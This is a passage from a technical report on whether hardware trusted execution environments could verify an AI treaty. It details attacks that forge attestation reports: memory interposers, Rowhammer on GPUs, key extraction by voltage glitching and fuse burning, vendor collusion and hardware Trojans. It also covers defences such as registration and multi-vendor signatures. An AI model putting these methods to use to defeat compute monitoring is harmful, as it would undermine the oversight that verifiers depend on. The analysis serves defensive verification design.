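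DDRop drops those writes, so the page keeps the data the attacker left in it, which decrypts to entries the attacker chose. The processor treats these entries as a table prepared by the module. The attacker's virtual machine can then map its own memory onto any physical address in the server. De Meulemeester and colleagues report that this step works every time and does not depend on a bug in the victim's software.

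They showed two main uses for it on up-to-date TDX machines. In one, they corrupted the encrypted settings of a victim's virtual machine. They could not choose the result because the victim's key differs from theirs, but the scrambled settings had an even chance of switching on debug mode. Fabricked used the same gamble against AMD. With debug mode on, the hypervisor could copy the victim's memory in readable form. They then restored the original ciphertext, and the victim kept running with an unchanged attestation status.

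In the other demonstration, the researchers started their own virtual machine, with any software they liked, and used the false page tables to reach the record where the TDX module keeps that machine's launch measurement. They replaced the measurement with that of an approved program. When the machine requested a report, the module issued a valid one containing the false measurement.

DDRop affects server SGX and SEV-SNP as well, because neither has freshness, though SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* calls the effect on SEV-SNP more limited. DDRop is also easier to conceal than TEE.fail. Earlier DDR5 interposers needed bulky equipment and a slowed memory bus, which someone might notice. DDRop uses a compact board that runs at full speed, and the researchers say a person can install it in minutes. They have published the board designs and firmware.

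### What TDX's stronger mode stops

TDX has two ways of protecting memory against changes, and the results depend on which one is in use. The default mode, logical integrity, attaches a single bit to each piece of memory to record whether it belongs to a protected virtual machine. The bit lets the processor refuse requests from ordinary host software, but it does not reveal whether someone has altered the ciphertext. Altered ciphertext simply decrypts to scrambled data, which is why the gamble on debug mode can succeed.

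The optional mode, cryptographic integrity, adds a message authentication code. When the processor writes data, it computes this short code from the ciphertext, the address and a secret key, and stores it in memory with the data. When it reads the data back, it recomputes the code and compares the result with the stored one. Descriptions of TDX usually give the code's length as 28 bits. Intel (2026) refers to a 29-bit integrity value, which presumably includes the ownership bit.

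Scrambled data would pass a 28-bit check by chance about once in 268 million (2^28) attempts, and each failure stops the virtual machine. At one attempt per second, a single server would need eight and a half years on average. Cryptographers usually prefer much longer codes, because many servers can make attempts in parallel. A prover with 1,250 servers working at that rate could expect one success every two and a half days, although each success would apply to only one machine and would follow millions of crashes, which a verifier ought to notice.

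An attacker who has an old block and its matching code, however, does not need luck. The code proves only that the processor once wrote this data to this address under this key, not that this was the latest write. A dropped write leaves both the old data and their code in place, so the comparison succeeds.

De Meulemeester and colleagues therefore find that cryptographic integrity prevents tampering only between memory areas with different keys. It blocks the attack on the victim's settings. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) confirms that the team showed this attack only in the default mode. Forging the launch measurement works in both modes because the attacker's virtual machine and its control record share one key, so everything the attacker writes there gets a valid integrity code.

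This makes the optional mode valuable to a cloud customer, who mainly fears that somebody will read its data. A treaty verifier is more afraid of a false report, in which the prover runs a forbidden workload in its own virtual machine and gives it the measurement of the approved program. The optional mode does not prevent this. A verifier that sent secret tests to the prover's data centre should still insist on cryptographic integrity because, like the cloud customer, it would need to keep its data secret.

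### What an attack costs

| Attack | Equipment | Listens or alters | Products affected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemBuster (2020) | About $170,000 | Listens | Early SGX, on DDR4 | Revealed which addresses an enclave used |
| BadRAM (2024) | Under $10 | Alters | SEV-SNP, and early SGX in part | Forged attestation on SEV-SNP |
| Battering RAM (2025) | About $50 | Alters | Server SGX and SEV-SNP, on DDR4 | Read enclave data; forged attestation on SEV-SNP |
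| WireTap (2025) | About $1,000 | Listens | Server SGX, on DDR4 | Extracted an attestation key |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Under $1,000 | Listens | Server SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP, on DDR5 | Extracted Intel's certified key for a machine, and signing keys from an AMD virtual machine |
| DDRop (2026) | Under $200 | Alters | Server SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP, on DDR5 | Read protected memory and forged attestation on TDX |

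The fall in price matters much more for hobbyists and criminals than for states, since a government could easily have paid $170,000 in 2020. Some companies that built services on TEEs had reassured their users that physical attacks needed a laboratory and expensive equipment, but this is no longer true.

Cheap attack hardware makes it easier for a state to attack many machines at once. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 AI chips, with eight in each server, and one DDRop board per server is enough. The parts cost $159 per board when bought for ten boards at once, not counting design and assembly. At that price, parts for all 1,250 servers would cost about $200,000, a very small fraction of the cost of the AI chips. The harder task would be installing the boards and keeping them hidden.

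These prices also leave out the skill involved. Several university groups spent months on this work, and TEE.fail had to work out how Intel's processors spread addresses across memory modules before it could record anything useful. But an attacker does that part only once, and DDRop has already published its result.

### Why an update cannot remove the weakness

Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them it could not update the memory encryption engine on current processors with microcode, and they expect interposers to remain a threat for the foreseeable future. Sakurai also concludes that a fix needs new hardware, and thinks it unrealistic as of 2026 to wait for one. Guaranteeing freshness also adds overhead, because the processor must keep track of what it last wrote for up to a terabyte of memory.

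Software can make particular attacks harder. A program can mix a new random number into a secret each time it writes the secret to memory, so that repeated values no longer produce repeated ciphertext and the attacker's dictionary of ciphertexts stops working. But developers would have to do this for every sensitive value in every program that matters, including the parts of the operating system that save registers. According to The Hacker News (2025), TEE.fail describes constant-time code as insufficient and software countermeasures against deterministic encryption as likely to be expensive.

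Randomised values also don't prevent replay, because an old block with its old random number is still valid. Trusted firmware could in principle read a new page table back from memory before relying on it, which might block the route DDRop used to attack TDX. But this check would protect only that table, and the interposer could still drop other writes.

Services can limit what an attacker can do with a stolen secret. Meta has said that WhatsApp's use of SEV-SNP includes extra protections that would stop TEE.fail attackers from impersonating its servers, although it did not dispute that the attack could extract secrets from the processor. Other operators have begun to accept only processors known to be in guarded buildings, or to ask for proof of a machine's location. This keeps out outsiders running servers at home, who were the main risk for blockchains that let anyone join. It would not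 stop the prover in a treaty from attacking its own machines, because its declared machines would all be on the approved list.

### The vendors' reply when the prover is the host

Intel and AMD have generally responded to each interposer attack by saying that physical attacks are outside their threat models. Replying to WireTap and Battering RAM, Intel wrote that its memory encryption offers "no integrity or anti-replay protection against attackers with physical capabilities", and that it had explained this in 2021. It suggested adding cryptographic integrity to protect against attacks that use aliases. When TEE.fail appeared, Intel (2025) acknowledged that the dictionary method now extended to its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable and Xeon 6 processors, but, like AMD, it continued to exclude physical attacks. SC Media reports that both companies also placed DDRop outside their threat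 models.

The reply is consistent, and the companies had published the exclusions before most of these attacks. A vendor that encrypts a terabyte of memory at full speed has to give up some protection, and customers had chosen larger memories over stronger guarantees. The reply also doesn't depend on trusting every technician. De Meulemeester and colleagues mention dishonest data-centre staff, tampering during delivery and government orders as ways to gain access to a cloud server, and a careful cloud company can at least guard against the first two.

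A prover that is also the host, however, needs none of these routes. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) quotes a description of TEE.fail as a three-minute attack. It can be hard for an intruder to get that much time with a machine in a guarded building, but not for the building's owner.

Because of this exclusion, Intel said it would not issue a CVE, the public identifier that security teams use to track a flaw, for WireTap or Battering RAM. There is also no fix, so the minimum required version does not rise, and a fully patched machine's attestation report does not reveal an interposer inside it to the verifier. The machine attacked in TEE.fail would have met a treaty requirement that every server have the vendor's latest approved version.

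The vendors' reply would be much stronger if neither state had unsupervised access to the machines. In the jointly guarded neutral data centre that Harack and colleagues propose, each side would watch for the other's interposers, and an attacker would have no physical access most of the time. The same might be true of a small number of servers in a locked room at the prover's site with inspectors present.

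Joint guarding has to begin early enough to stop the prover from taking a usable key beforehand, because a later inspection may not reveal the theft. A DDRop board presumably has to stay in the machine while the prover uses it, so inspectors who open the case might find it, unless the prover has built the circuit into the memory module. But a prover who takes a key with TEE.fail can remove the interposer the same day, leaving no sign of the attack for inspectors to find. Sakurai suggests resetting an SGX machine's stored platform data when the machine enters service, so that nobody can later use the old data to forge reports. The verifier would want to witness that reset and reject the machine's earlier credentials from then on.

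Guards and inspectors would also need access to the prover's servers. The prover would worry that someone who opened a server to look for an interposer could also install one, since the data on the memory wires include the prover's models. Both states would therefore want their own people present whenever anyone touched a memory module.

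## Confidential computing on AI accelerators

An attacker can fit an interposer between a main processor and its memory because the memory modules plug into the motherboard. In data-centre GPUs, the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits inside the same sealed package as the processor, so an attacker would have to cut the package open to reach the wires. Most AI computation happens on GPUs, but attacks on main processors still matter because a GPU in NVIDIA's confidential mode gets its data and instructions from a confidential virtual machine on the main processor.

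### How the confidential mode works

NVIDIA has published only outlines of its GPUs' confidential computing mode. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs much of the rest from NVIDIA's patents, the open-source parts of its drivers, and traffic intercepted on an H100 server.

During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique identity key into each GPU's fuses. Only one small security processor on the chip appears to have access to it. When the GPU starts, it checks NVIDIA's signatures on its firmware, then mixes a fused secret with measurements of that firmware to derive an attestation key. The identity key signs a certificate for the attestation key, and further certificates link the identity key to NVIDIA's root key.

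NVIDIA's driver runs inside the confidential virtual machine. The driver and the GPU establish a shared secret, from which they derive 44 keys for different channels and directions. The virtual machine also requests a signed report from the GPU. This report contains 64 records, each with a hash of a component such as firmware or a configuration, and the virtual machine compares the hashes with reference values.

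Attestation of an NVIDIA GPU depends on NVIDIA, which issues the GPU's certificates, runs the service that shows whether it has revoked them, and publishes the reference values. The company describes attestation as "independent confirmation" that a system is authentic and unmodified, but the confirmation may be independent only of the machine's owner. Two states can calculate a virtual machine's expected measurement themselves, but they would have to accept NVIDIA's values for its closed firmware.

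Because the GPU cannot read the virtual machine's private memory, the driver encrypts data and puts them in a staging buffer in ordinary memory, which the hypervisor can also reach. The GPU fetches the data, checks that nobody has altered them, and decrypts them into a protected region of its own memory. Both sides keep a counter that changes the encryption of every message, so the GPU rejects replayed messages. Memory encryption on server processors lacks this protection, known as freshness.

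A firewall keeps the host out of the protected region and away from most of the GPU's control registers. Gu and colleagues tested it by reading all 4.2 million positions in the H100's register space. About 8 per cent returned a nonzero value with confidential mode off, but only 1,042 positions did with it on. NVIDIA has not documented what most of its control registers do, so outsiders cannot tell whether leaving these 1,042 open is safe.

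### What the GPU leaves readable

While a GPU is working, its memory holds the model, the users' text and any secret test the verifier has sent. The H100 does not encrypt this memory, according to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), a study of the speed and cost of running language models in TEEs. The package is the main protection against someone with physical access, and the threat model excludes attackers who open it. Gu and colleagues expect that trying to open it would probably destroy the chip. A state could practise on spare H100s, but it would then have to repeat the operation on a working GPU without the verifier noticing.

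The links between GPUs are easier to reach. Large models need several GPUs, which exchange data through NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection, and through separate switch chips. On the H100, NVIDIA's confidential mode for several GPUs encrypts traffic between the main processor and the GPUs but leaves NVLink traffic unencrypted for speed. Someone who tapped these links could read parts of the computation, or perhaps change them, without opening a chip. The alternative, sending all traffic through the main processor, is slower. The design paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic excludes the security of these links, so a verifier could not adopt its design unchanged for a model spread over several GPUs.

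Blackwell, the GPU generation after the H100, is supposed to close both gaps. *Confidential LLM Inference* reports that the B100, a Blackwell chip, encrypts its memory and its NVLink traffic, but the study could not measure either feature because no cloud company offered the chip in confidential mode at the time. Gu and colleagues say only that NVLink encryption is expected on Blackwell. Even if both features work as described, a verifier would still need to know whether the encryption has the weaknesses that TEE.fail and DDRop exploited in server memory.

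NVIDIA also plans to replace the staging buffer with a scheme called Trusted I/O, which would let the GPU read the virtual machine's private memory directly over a hardware-encrypted link. This would remove some of the software that can fail to protect the right data. Gu and colleagues found from NVIDIA's release notes that both generations still used the staging buffer, although Linux gained initial support for Trusted I/O in February 2026.

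### Genuine GPUs and forged processor reports

The GPU's report covers its firmware and configuration, but not the model or the code that runs it, which the virtual machine sends later. Verifying which model ran therefore depends on the main processor's attestation. The virtual machine also holds the keys for its encrypted channel to the GPU, and the readable data before it is sent. Gu and colleagues conclude that anyone who compromises the virtual machine also undermines the GPU's protection. In the start-up sequence they reconstructed, the virtual machine checks the GPU without being checked in return.

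In TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues used the key they had extracted to forge TDX reports, then targeted dstack, Phala Network's toolkit for running applications in TDX virtual machines. Without breaking a GPU or taking a key from one, they presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. Two applications built on dstack, one for hosting programming notebooks and the other a front end for a language model, passed NVIDIA's attestation while running outside any TEE.

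A prover with a forged processor report could easily supply real GPU reports to go with it, since it would own thousands of genuine GPUs. Even a complete list of the GPUs' identity keys would not help the verifier much, because every listed GPU could pass attestation while software other than what the forged report describes controlled what it computed.

One possible improvement is to tie the two reports together. Intel's Trust Authority service collects evidence from the TDX virtual machine and the GPU separately, checks the first itself and forwards the second to NVIDIA. A draft on the website of the IETF, an Internet standards body, proposes a combined format for TDX virtual machines and NVIDIA GPUs in Microsoft's Azure cloud, for users who need proof that the parts belong together. For example, a virtual machine could include a fingerprint of its GPU connection in its signed report. A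 verifier could then detect an uncompromised virtual machine that was presenting a report from somebody else's GPU. But this would not have stopped an attacker with Intel's key from signing a report with a forged fingerprint.

The weakness is therefore in the main processor, and a better GPU alone cannot fix it. If a treaty required Blackwell GPUs but allowed current TDX servers, a prover could still use the attacks on TDX.

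### Flipping bits in GPU memory

GPUs are also vulnerable to Rowhammer, a flaw in memory chips that lets a program flip bits in one row of memory cells by accessing a neighbouring row so often that charge leaks. Researchers had already used Rowhammer on a GPU to damage AI models by randomly corrupting their weights. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) went further by targeting the GPU's page tables. They placed their own program's page table where a bit was known to flip. The flip changed an entry in that table so that it pointed to another of their page tables, which let the program rewrite its own address translations and reach all of the GPU's memory.

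The attack needs only a program with no special rights. The researchers used it to steal secret keys from another program and to copy the weights of a language model. By changing a single branch in NVIDIA's mathematics library, they cut the accuracy of image-recognition models from as much as 80 per cent to zero. They then exploited bugs in NVIDIA's driver to take control of the whole computer. The Hacker News (2026) lists two related attacks, GDDRHammer and GeForge.

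There is no evidence yet that GPUBreach works on a GPU in confidential mode, and Lin and colleagues list its applicability there as "Unknown". They demonstrated the attack on the RTX A6000, a workstation card with GDDR6 memory, with error correction switched off. They write that nobody has demonstrated Rowhammer on server GPUs with HBM2 or HBM3 memory.

"Unknown" should not reassure a verifier much, because the attack depends on unified virtual memory, which lets the GPU and the main processor share addresses, and confidential mode supports it. Lin and colleagues also cite a security notice in which NVIDIA indicated that Rowhammer may affect several generations, including Hopper and Blackwell. Error correction makes the attack harder, but researchers have bypassed it on main processors by flipping three or more bits at once. Lin and colleagues recommend adding authentication codes to page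 tables to detect changed entries, or using memory that tracks and counters repeated access.

GPUBreach starts with the attacker's program already running on the GPU, so the risk under a treaty would depend largely on who chooses the code. An approved inference program that runs only reviewed code would give the prover no obvious way to launch the attack. The risk would be higher at a site where the prover could submit its own training code to a monitored GPU.

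In the last stage of the attack, Lin and colleagues were able to take over the computer because NVIDIA's driver trusts some data that the GPU writes. In confidential mode, that driver runs inside the protected virtual machine, so a corrupted GPU might be able to attack the virtual machine that uses it. Nobody appears to have tested this.

### What outsiders have examined

The study by Gu and colleagues is the most detailed outside examination of the mode's security among those discussed here. They found six paths that data take between the virtual machine and the GPU. On several of them, the host could see or change information about a transfer but not its contents. For example, the driver encrypts its commands to the GPU's control processor but leaves the queue positions readable and unprotected, so a hostile host might be able to repeat, reorder or skip commands. The host could also tamper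 with the signals that tell the driver the GPU has finished erasing memory. None of these weaknesses amounts to stealing a model or forging an attestation report. The researchers reported them all to NVIDIA.

CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for running programs on its GPUs, uses the sixth path to carry model weights, user data and code. Much of the CUDA software is closed-source. Gu and colleagues could see which keys it requested but not how it used them, so they rated its security as unknown and could only suggest how it should work. Most of the weaknesses they found were in parts they could observe, so their findings provide little evidence about the security of the rest. They tested only a single H100 because their server did not support confidential mode with several GPUs.

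Other independent work has mostly addressed different questions. The security company CENSUS tried out attestation on early-access Google Cloud machines with TDX and H100 GPUs and found that the main steps worked as expected. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) measured how much spare capacity an operator should set aside when serving two language models. Both results help customers decide whether to buy the service, but the CENSUS test doesn't rule out that a dishonest machine owner could also obtain a correct attestation report, and the benchmark did not look for security flaws.

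The field is also young. The 2024 survey *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* could not examine the H100's complete confidential workflow because NVIDIA was still developing the software libraries. By then, researchers had been publishing attacks on SGX for at least six years.

A clean record counts as evidence of security only if the people searching would probably have found a flaw. Let P be the probability, before any search, that the mode has a serious flaw, and c the chance that a search would find it. If the search finds nothing, the probability becomes

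P(flaw, given nothing found) = P(1 − c) / ( P(1 − c) + 1 − P )

Suppose a verifier starts out 90 per cent sure that a GPU's confidential mode has a flaw, which seems reasonable given the record of SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP. If a search that would catch nine flaws in ten finds nothing, that probability falls to 47 per cent. If the search would catch only one in ten, it falls only to 89 per cent. These numbers are invented, but the published work on confidential mode is probably closer to the second case, because the CUDA path is closed and only one GPU was tested.

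### Tests on current accelerators

A few experiments on a server with several Blackwell GPUs in confidential mode could replace much of this guesswork, though some would need NVIDIA's cooperation.

Researchers could start with the links between GPUs, because both the security claim and the test are simple. They could tap NVLink while the GPUs exchange known data and check whether the traffic is readable, whether repeated data produces repeated ciphertext, and whether the receiving GPU accepts altered or old messages. NVIDIA could publish how GPU memory encryption works and whether it guarantees freshness. A laboratory could then open sacrificial chips to confirm this and measure how often a skilled team can reach the memory without destroying the GPU.

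Rowhammer tests should use HBM with error correction and confidential mode on, since a treaty site would presumably run that way. A week of testing without any bit flips would be weak evidence that the memory is secure. The evidence would be stronger if several groups had tried for a year with details of the memory layout from the manufacturer. For the CUDA path, engineers from both states would need to read the source code and confirm that the installed software matches it, though NVIDIA has commercial reasons to refuse them access.

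The last experiment would repeat TEE.fail's borrowed attestation against the newest combined checks. The researchers would hold an extracted processor key and could forge any link between the processor's report and the GPU's. This experiment should be run first, and it would probably cost less than opening chips. If the forged pair still passed, a verifier could not rely on attestation to show which model had run, even if the GPU did well in every other test.

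## Stolen keys, vendor keys and hidden changes to chips

Anyone who holds a chip's attestation key can sign reports that look exactly like the chip's own. TEE.fail extracted such keys by tapping the wires to memory. A prover could also extract the key from inside the chip, get help from the company that certifies the keys, or use a chip altered to misreport what it runs.

### Taking the key out of the chip

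AMD keeps the key that signs SEV-SNP reports in its secure processor, where an interposer can't reach it. Buhren and Krachenfels (2021), in *One Glitch to Rule Them All*, reached it through fault injection, deliberately causing a chip to make errors. When the secure processor starts, its read-only boot code loads a public key from a memory chip on the motherboard and compares the key's hash with one that AMD built in. It then uses this public key to check AMD's signatures on the firmware. The researchers briefly lowered the supply voltage during the comparison, retrying until the boot code accepted their own public key. After that, the secure processor ran any firmware they had signed, including a program that copied out the chip's secrets.

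The attack used a controller board that cost about $30 and a memory chip programmer that cost about $12. Each attempt took about three seconds and nearly all failed, but the controller automatically reset the machine and tried again. On average, the attack succeeded after 13.5 minutes on a Zen 1 processor and 46.5 minutes on a Zen 3 processor. The Zen 3 attack also required less than four hours of preparation. The attack worked on all three processor generations that then supported AMD's confidential computing technology. AMD acknowledged the findings but made no official statement.

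A voltage fault disturbs a large part of the chip at once. Laboratories that look for manufacturing defects have much more precise tools. Silicon is transparent to infrared light, so a laser aimed at the back of a chip can reach the transistors, and the reflected light varies slightly with their voltage. In 2017 Shahin Tajik, Heiko Lohrke and colleagues in Berlin used this effect to read decrypted data from a commercial chip with 28-nanometre features. They estimated that an attacker would need less than ten working days. A focused ion beam can cut wires inside a chip and add new ones. An attacker can use it to disconnect a sensor that protects a secret, or to bring a buried signal to the surface where a needle can touch it.

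Such methods have worked on chips sold for their security. In 2010 Christopher Tarnovsky, an American hardware specialist, showed that he could read secrets from an Infineon microcontroller of a type that protected keys in personal computers. He dissolved the package, got through a protective wire mesh and tapped the chip's internal connections with tiny needles. The work took about six months. The computer maker Raspberry Pi later offered a $20,000 prize for reading a locked secret from its RP2350 microcontroller. One winning entry, announced in January 2025, used a laser to disrupt the chip's signature check, and another used a focused ion beam to read the memory cells directly.

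Researchers have also recovered Intel's fuse keys without cutting into a chip. In August 2024, Mark Ermolov announced that he had extracted root SGX keys from a low-end processor. He used older flaws to put the processor into a debugging mode meant for Intel's engineers. Intel replied that the machine lacked the fixes for those flaws and that the manufacturer had not locked it properly.

Nobody has publicly used a laser or an ion beam to take an attestation key from a current server processor. These processors have much smaller features than the chips in the published cases, which makes the work harder. But a state laboratory could spend years on one processor model and destroy hundreds of samples, while Tarnovsky worked largely alone. Given what much smaller teams have done, it seems reasonable to assume that a state-level attacker would eventually succeed.

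### Reading a secret by writing to it

On AMD's first SEV-SNP processors, a prover can extract the root secret without a laboratory. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, did this on an EPYC 7003-series server using only software. They needed full control of the host, including the ability to rewrite the firmware stored on the motherboard. They ran their own code on the secure processor by exploiting a flaw in its read-only boot code. AMD had disclosed the flaw in 2021 with few details.

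Code running there could not read the fuses that hold the root secret, because the boot code blocks all reads of them before any other firmware starts. But AMD had not blocked writes to them. Burning a fuse permanently turns a 0 into a 1, and burning a 1 again changes nothing, so the researchers could burn one bit, restart the machine and see whether its attestation key had changed. If it had, the bit had been a 0. After repeating this for all 256 bits, they knew the original secret.

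This turns the chip's secret into a string of ones, so the server can no longer sign as itself. The attacker still has the original secret, and AMD's certificates still validate keys derived from it. The attacker could therefore sign reports that appear to come from the chip AMD certified, although it no longer exists in that form.

Shen and Qin reported the fuse problem to AMD in April 2026. Three weeks later, AMD replied that one of its experts did not think any action was necessary, because the attack first requires the older flaw. That reply is less convincing because the older flaw is in code that AMD cannot change. A verifier can reject machines that run the old firmware, because each version has its own key, but this defence fails once somebody has the root secret.

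### What one stolen key can do

AMD derives the key for each firmware version by hashing the root secret repeatedly. In simplified form,

seed(v) = H^(255 − v)(root)

where v is the firmware's security version number, from 0 to 255, and H^n means applying the hash function n times. Firmware at version 20 receives the root secret hashed 235 times. It can hash this once more to get the seed for version 19, but it cannot undo a hash to reach version 21. As with Intel's chipset key, however, a thief with the root secret can calculate the seed for every version. Buhren and Krachenfels obtained it by giving their own firmware the version number 255, for which the number of hashes is zero.

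With the stolen key, the thief can forge a report on an ordinary laptop. The verifier sends a fresh random number meant for a monitored server. The laptop puts that number into a report, adds the approved launch measurement and the latest firmware version, marks debugging as off, and signs the report with the stolen key. AMD's certificate confirms that the key belongs to a genuine chip. Buhren and Krachenfels point out that the key can come from any suitable processor, so the thief can work in private and never touch the server he wants to imitate.

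If the verifier checked only that each signature came from a genuine chip, an attacker could use one stolen key to sign reports for a whole data centre. SEV-SNP reports normally contain a chip identifier, and a verifier that compared identifiers would notice the same one in reports from a thousand servers. But as Asad and colleagues explain, AMD also offers cloud companies a signing key whose certificates leave the identifier out, because some of these companies do not want customers to know which chip they are using. A treaty verifier should refuse reports signed with that kind of key.

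Registration limits the damage further. Sakurai proposes that an organisation read the identifier of each chip while it controls the machine, then sign its own certificate for that identifier. A verifier later accepts a report only if the chip has a certificate from both the vendor and the organisation. The extra check takes about five milliseconds. Under a treaty, inspectors from both states could issue these certificates when the servers were installed. A key stolen from a spare processor would then be useless, and an attacker who stole a key from a registered processor could forge reports only from that processor.

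The prover would therefore have to extract a key from every server whose reports it wanted to fake. The 2021 attack took four hours of preparation and 46.5 minutes of waiting per processor. At that speed, 1,250 servers with one processor each would take about 6,000 hours, or 15 working weeks for ten technicians. This would be slow and create more chances for someone to notice or talk, but a state could manage it. The state could also extract the keys before the inspectors arrived, because registering a chip does not change the secret in its fuses.

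Revocation helps only when somebody knows about the theft. AMD publishes a list of certificates that verifiers should no longer accept. It could not revoke the permanent keys it used before SEV-SNP. Sakurai would also let the organisation withdraw its own certificate without waiting for the vendor. But a forged report looks like a real one, so the verifier would not know which chip to revoke. When researchers publish a way to extract the root secret from a whole series of processors, as Shen and Qin did, the safest response is to reject the entire series.

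### The company that certifies the keys

A prover does not have to steal anything if the chip's vendor cooperates. Asad and colleagues write that an SEV-SNP customer exchanges trust in many parties for "concentrated trust in one". Sakurai notes that TEE vendors can certify each chip's attestation key because they know either the key or the secret behind it, so a vendor could help a prover in several ways.

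| What the vendor does | What the verifier receives | What could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Certifies a key for a chip that nobody built | A valid report with an unknown chip identifier | A list of registered chips |
| Certifies a second key for a registered chip | A valid report with a known identifier and an unfamiliar key | A record of each chip's keys, renewed after every update |
| Hands over a registered chip's secret | A valid report with the right identifier and the right key | Nothing in the report |
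| Signs dishonest firmware under the current version number | A valid report from the real chip | Comparing the installed firmware with reviewed source code |

Malicious firmware would work because AMD's keys depend on the firmware's version number, not its contents, so two different programs with the same number receive the same key. Shen and Qin discuss adding a fingerprint of the firmware to the key calculation, so that an altered program would get a different key. AMD could then no longer release several builds under one number or let machines sign as an older version.

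There is no public evidence that AMD, Intel or NVIDIA has done any of this for a government. The worry comes from what governments have done with other companies. In 2016 the FBI obtained an American court order requiring Apple to write software that would weaken the passcode protection on a dead attacker's iPhone. The phone would accept only software signed by Apple. Apple refused, and the government dropped the case after finding another way into the phone, so the courts never settled whether it could compel such a signature. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. A Chinese chip maker would probably find it much harder than Apple did to refuse in public.

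A government might also bypass the company's management. In 2011 an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch company that certified websites, issued false certificates for Google, and somebody used them to intercept the communications of people in Iran. Access can last far longer when the owners cooperate. The Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF reported in 2020 that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, and had for decades read messages that other governments sent with its machines. Those governments had bought from a neutral country partly to avoid being spied on in this way.

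After the DigiNotar break-in, browser makers began requiring website certificates to appear in public logs. States could demand the same for attestation certificates. Verifiers would then reject any certificate missing from the log, so an invented chip, or a second key for a registered chip, could not pass verification without leaving a public record. But a vendor that handed over an existing secret would not need to issue a new certificate, so the log would not reveal the handover.

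A dispute over NVIDIA's chips suggests how a state might react to a root of trust held by its rival. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip the company had designed for the Chinese market under American export rules. The regulator cited calls in the US Congress for exported chips to include location tracking, and claims that NVIDIA's technology for tracking and remote shutdown was already mature. NVIDIA denied that its chips contained backdoors for remote access or control. Its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote a few days later that they had no kill switches either.

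The regulator did not publish technical evidence, and China had commercial reasons to steer buyers towards its own chips. The accusation concerned remote control rather than false attestation. But NVIDIA had no practical way to prove its denial to a government that did not want to take its word. A Chinese verifier asked to accept an American data centre's reports would face the same problem, with more at stake.

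### Altering the chip itself

A hardware Trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuits. A Trojan could release the root secret when it received a certain sequence of data, or let a program overwrite its own launch measurement. The chip would otherwise work normally, its certificate would be genuine, and no update could remove the circuit.

In 2016 a University of Michigan team manufactured a processor with a working Trojan, a hidden circuit that could be as small as a single logic gate. The circuit collected a little electric charge each time a rare event occurred and, once it had enough, gave an ordinary program full control of the machine. Normal tests would be very unlikely to trigger the event often enough to activate the circuit.

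An attacker may be able to tamper with a chip by swapping parts of its design, without adding any circuit. Engineers assemble chips from libraries of standard cells, which are small ready-made circuits with simple functions. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) compared how the cells in four such libraries look under an electron microscope from the back of the chip. Every library contained pairs of cells that look almost or exactly the same but do different things. Most of these pairs do opposite things. For example, one cell passes a signal on unchanged while the other inverts it. By swapping such cells, they designed a backdoor for Ibex, an open processor core, that gives a program privileges it should not have. One person with access to the design files on their way into production could make such a swap without the factory's cooperation.

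The microscope images came from an experiment by Puschner, Moos and colleagues (2022), in *Red Team vs. Blue Team*. One group introduced small differences between four chips and their plans, and another searched for them by comparing the plans with images of the chips. The searchers found 37 of the 40 differences, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*. The three they missed were all on the chip with the smallest features, at 28 nanometres. Dorschel and colleagues later found every difference with an improved method, which also raised fewer false alarms on three of the four chips.

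These detection rates are probably higher than treaty inspectors would achieve. A careful attacker would choose replacement cells that look like the originals, but the first group did not select theirs this way. Dorschel and colleagues found more lookalikes in the cell library with the smallest features, and current AI chips have much smaller features still. A better microscope might not help, because the cells have similar shapes. Imaging that reveals chemical differences in the silicon might distinguish some pairs, but the researchers expect it to be expensive and difficult over a whole chip. Designers could avoid lookalike cells with little overhead, but only in future chips.

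Electron microscopy also destroys the chip, because technicians have to grind or etch it away to reach the circuits. X-ray methods can leave the chip intact, but according to Dorschel and colleagues, these methods currently either need a particle accelerator or show too little detail. For this reason, Harack and colleagues think nobody can fully inspect an advanced chip and then use it.

Sampling solves part of this problem. If an attacker changed the masks, the templates from which a factory prints every chip of a model, the Trojan would be in every chip, and a verifier would need to destroy only a handful, provided the microscope could reveal the change. A prover that mixed altered chips with unaltered ones would be harder to catch. If 100 of 10,000 chips were altered, a verifier that destroyed 50 at random would have a 40 per cent chance of including an altered one. It would have to destroy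 about 300 to raise the chance to 95 per cent, and it could still miss the alteration when it examined the chip.

Electrical tests leave the chip intact, but they are less sensitive. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) reports that measuring a chip's side channels typically misses any Trojan smaller than about a thousandth to a ten-thousandth of the design. By that rule, a hidden circuit of several million transistors might escape notice on a chip with 50 billion. Better methods may have appeared since 2015, but the Michigan Trojan was at least a hundred thousand times smaller than such a circuit.

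Imaging also works only if the original design is clean. Puschner's and Dorschel's groups both assumed that it was clean when it left the company and looked for later changes. If the vendor had put a backdoor into the design, even a perfect image of the chip would show no difference. The two states would have to review the design as well, but vendors guard their designs closely.

No one has published proof that a state has placed a Trojan in the silicon of a commercial processor. A state would also have to plan such an attack years ahead, since the altered chips must be in the data centre before the treaty's inspectors arrive. For a treaty signed soon, key theft and help from a vendor seem more likely, because both work with existing chips.

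### Requiring several vendors' signatures

One defense against these attacks is to require signatures from several vendors, preferably in different countries, so that no single company or government could forge everything the verifier needs. Today's AI servers already produce two signed reports, but both usually come from American companies. A stronger version would add a processor from a Chinese vendor.

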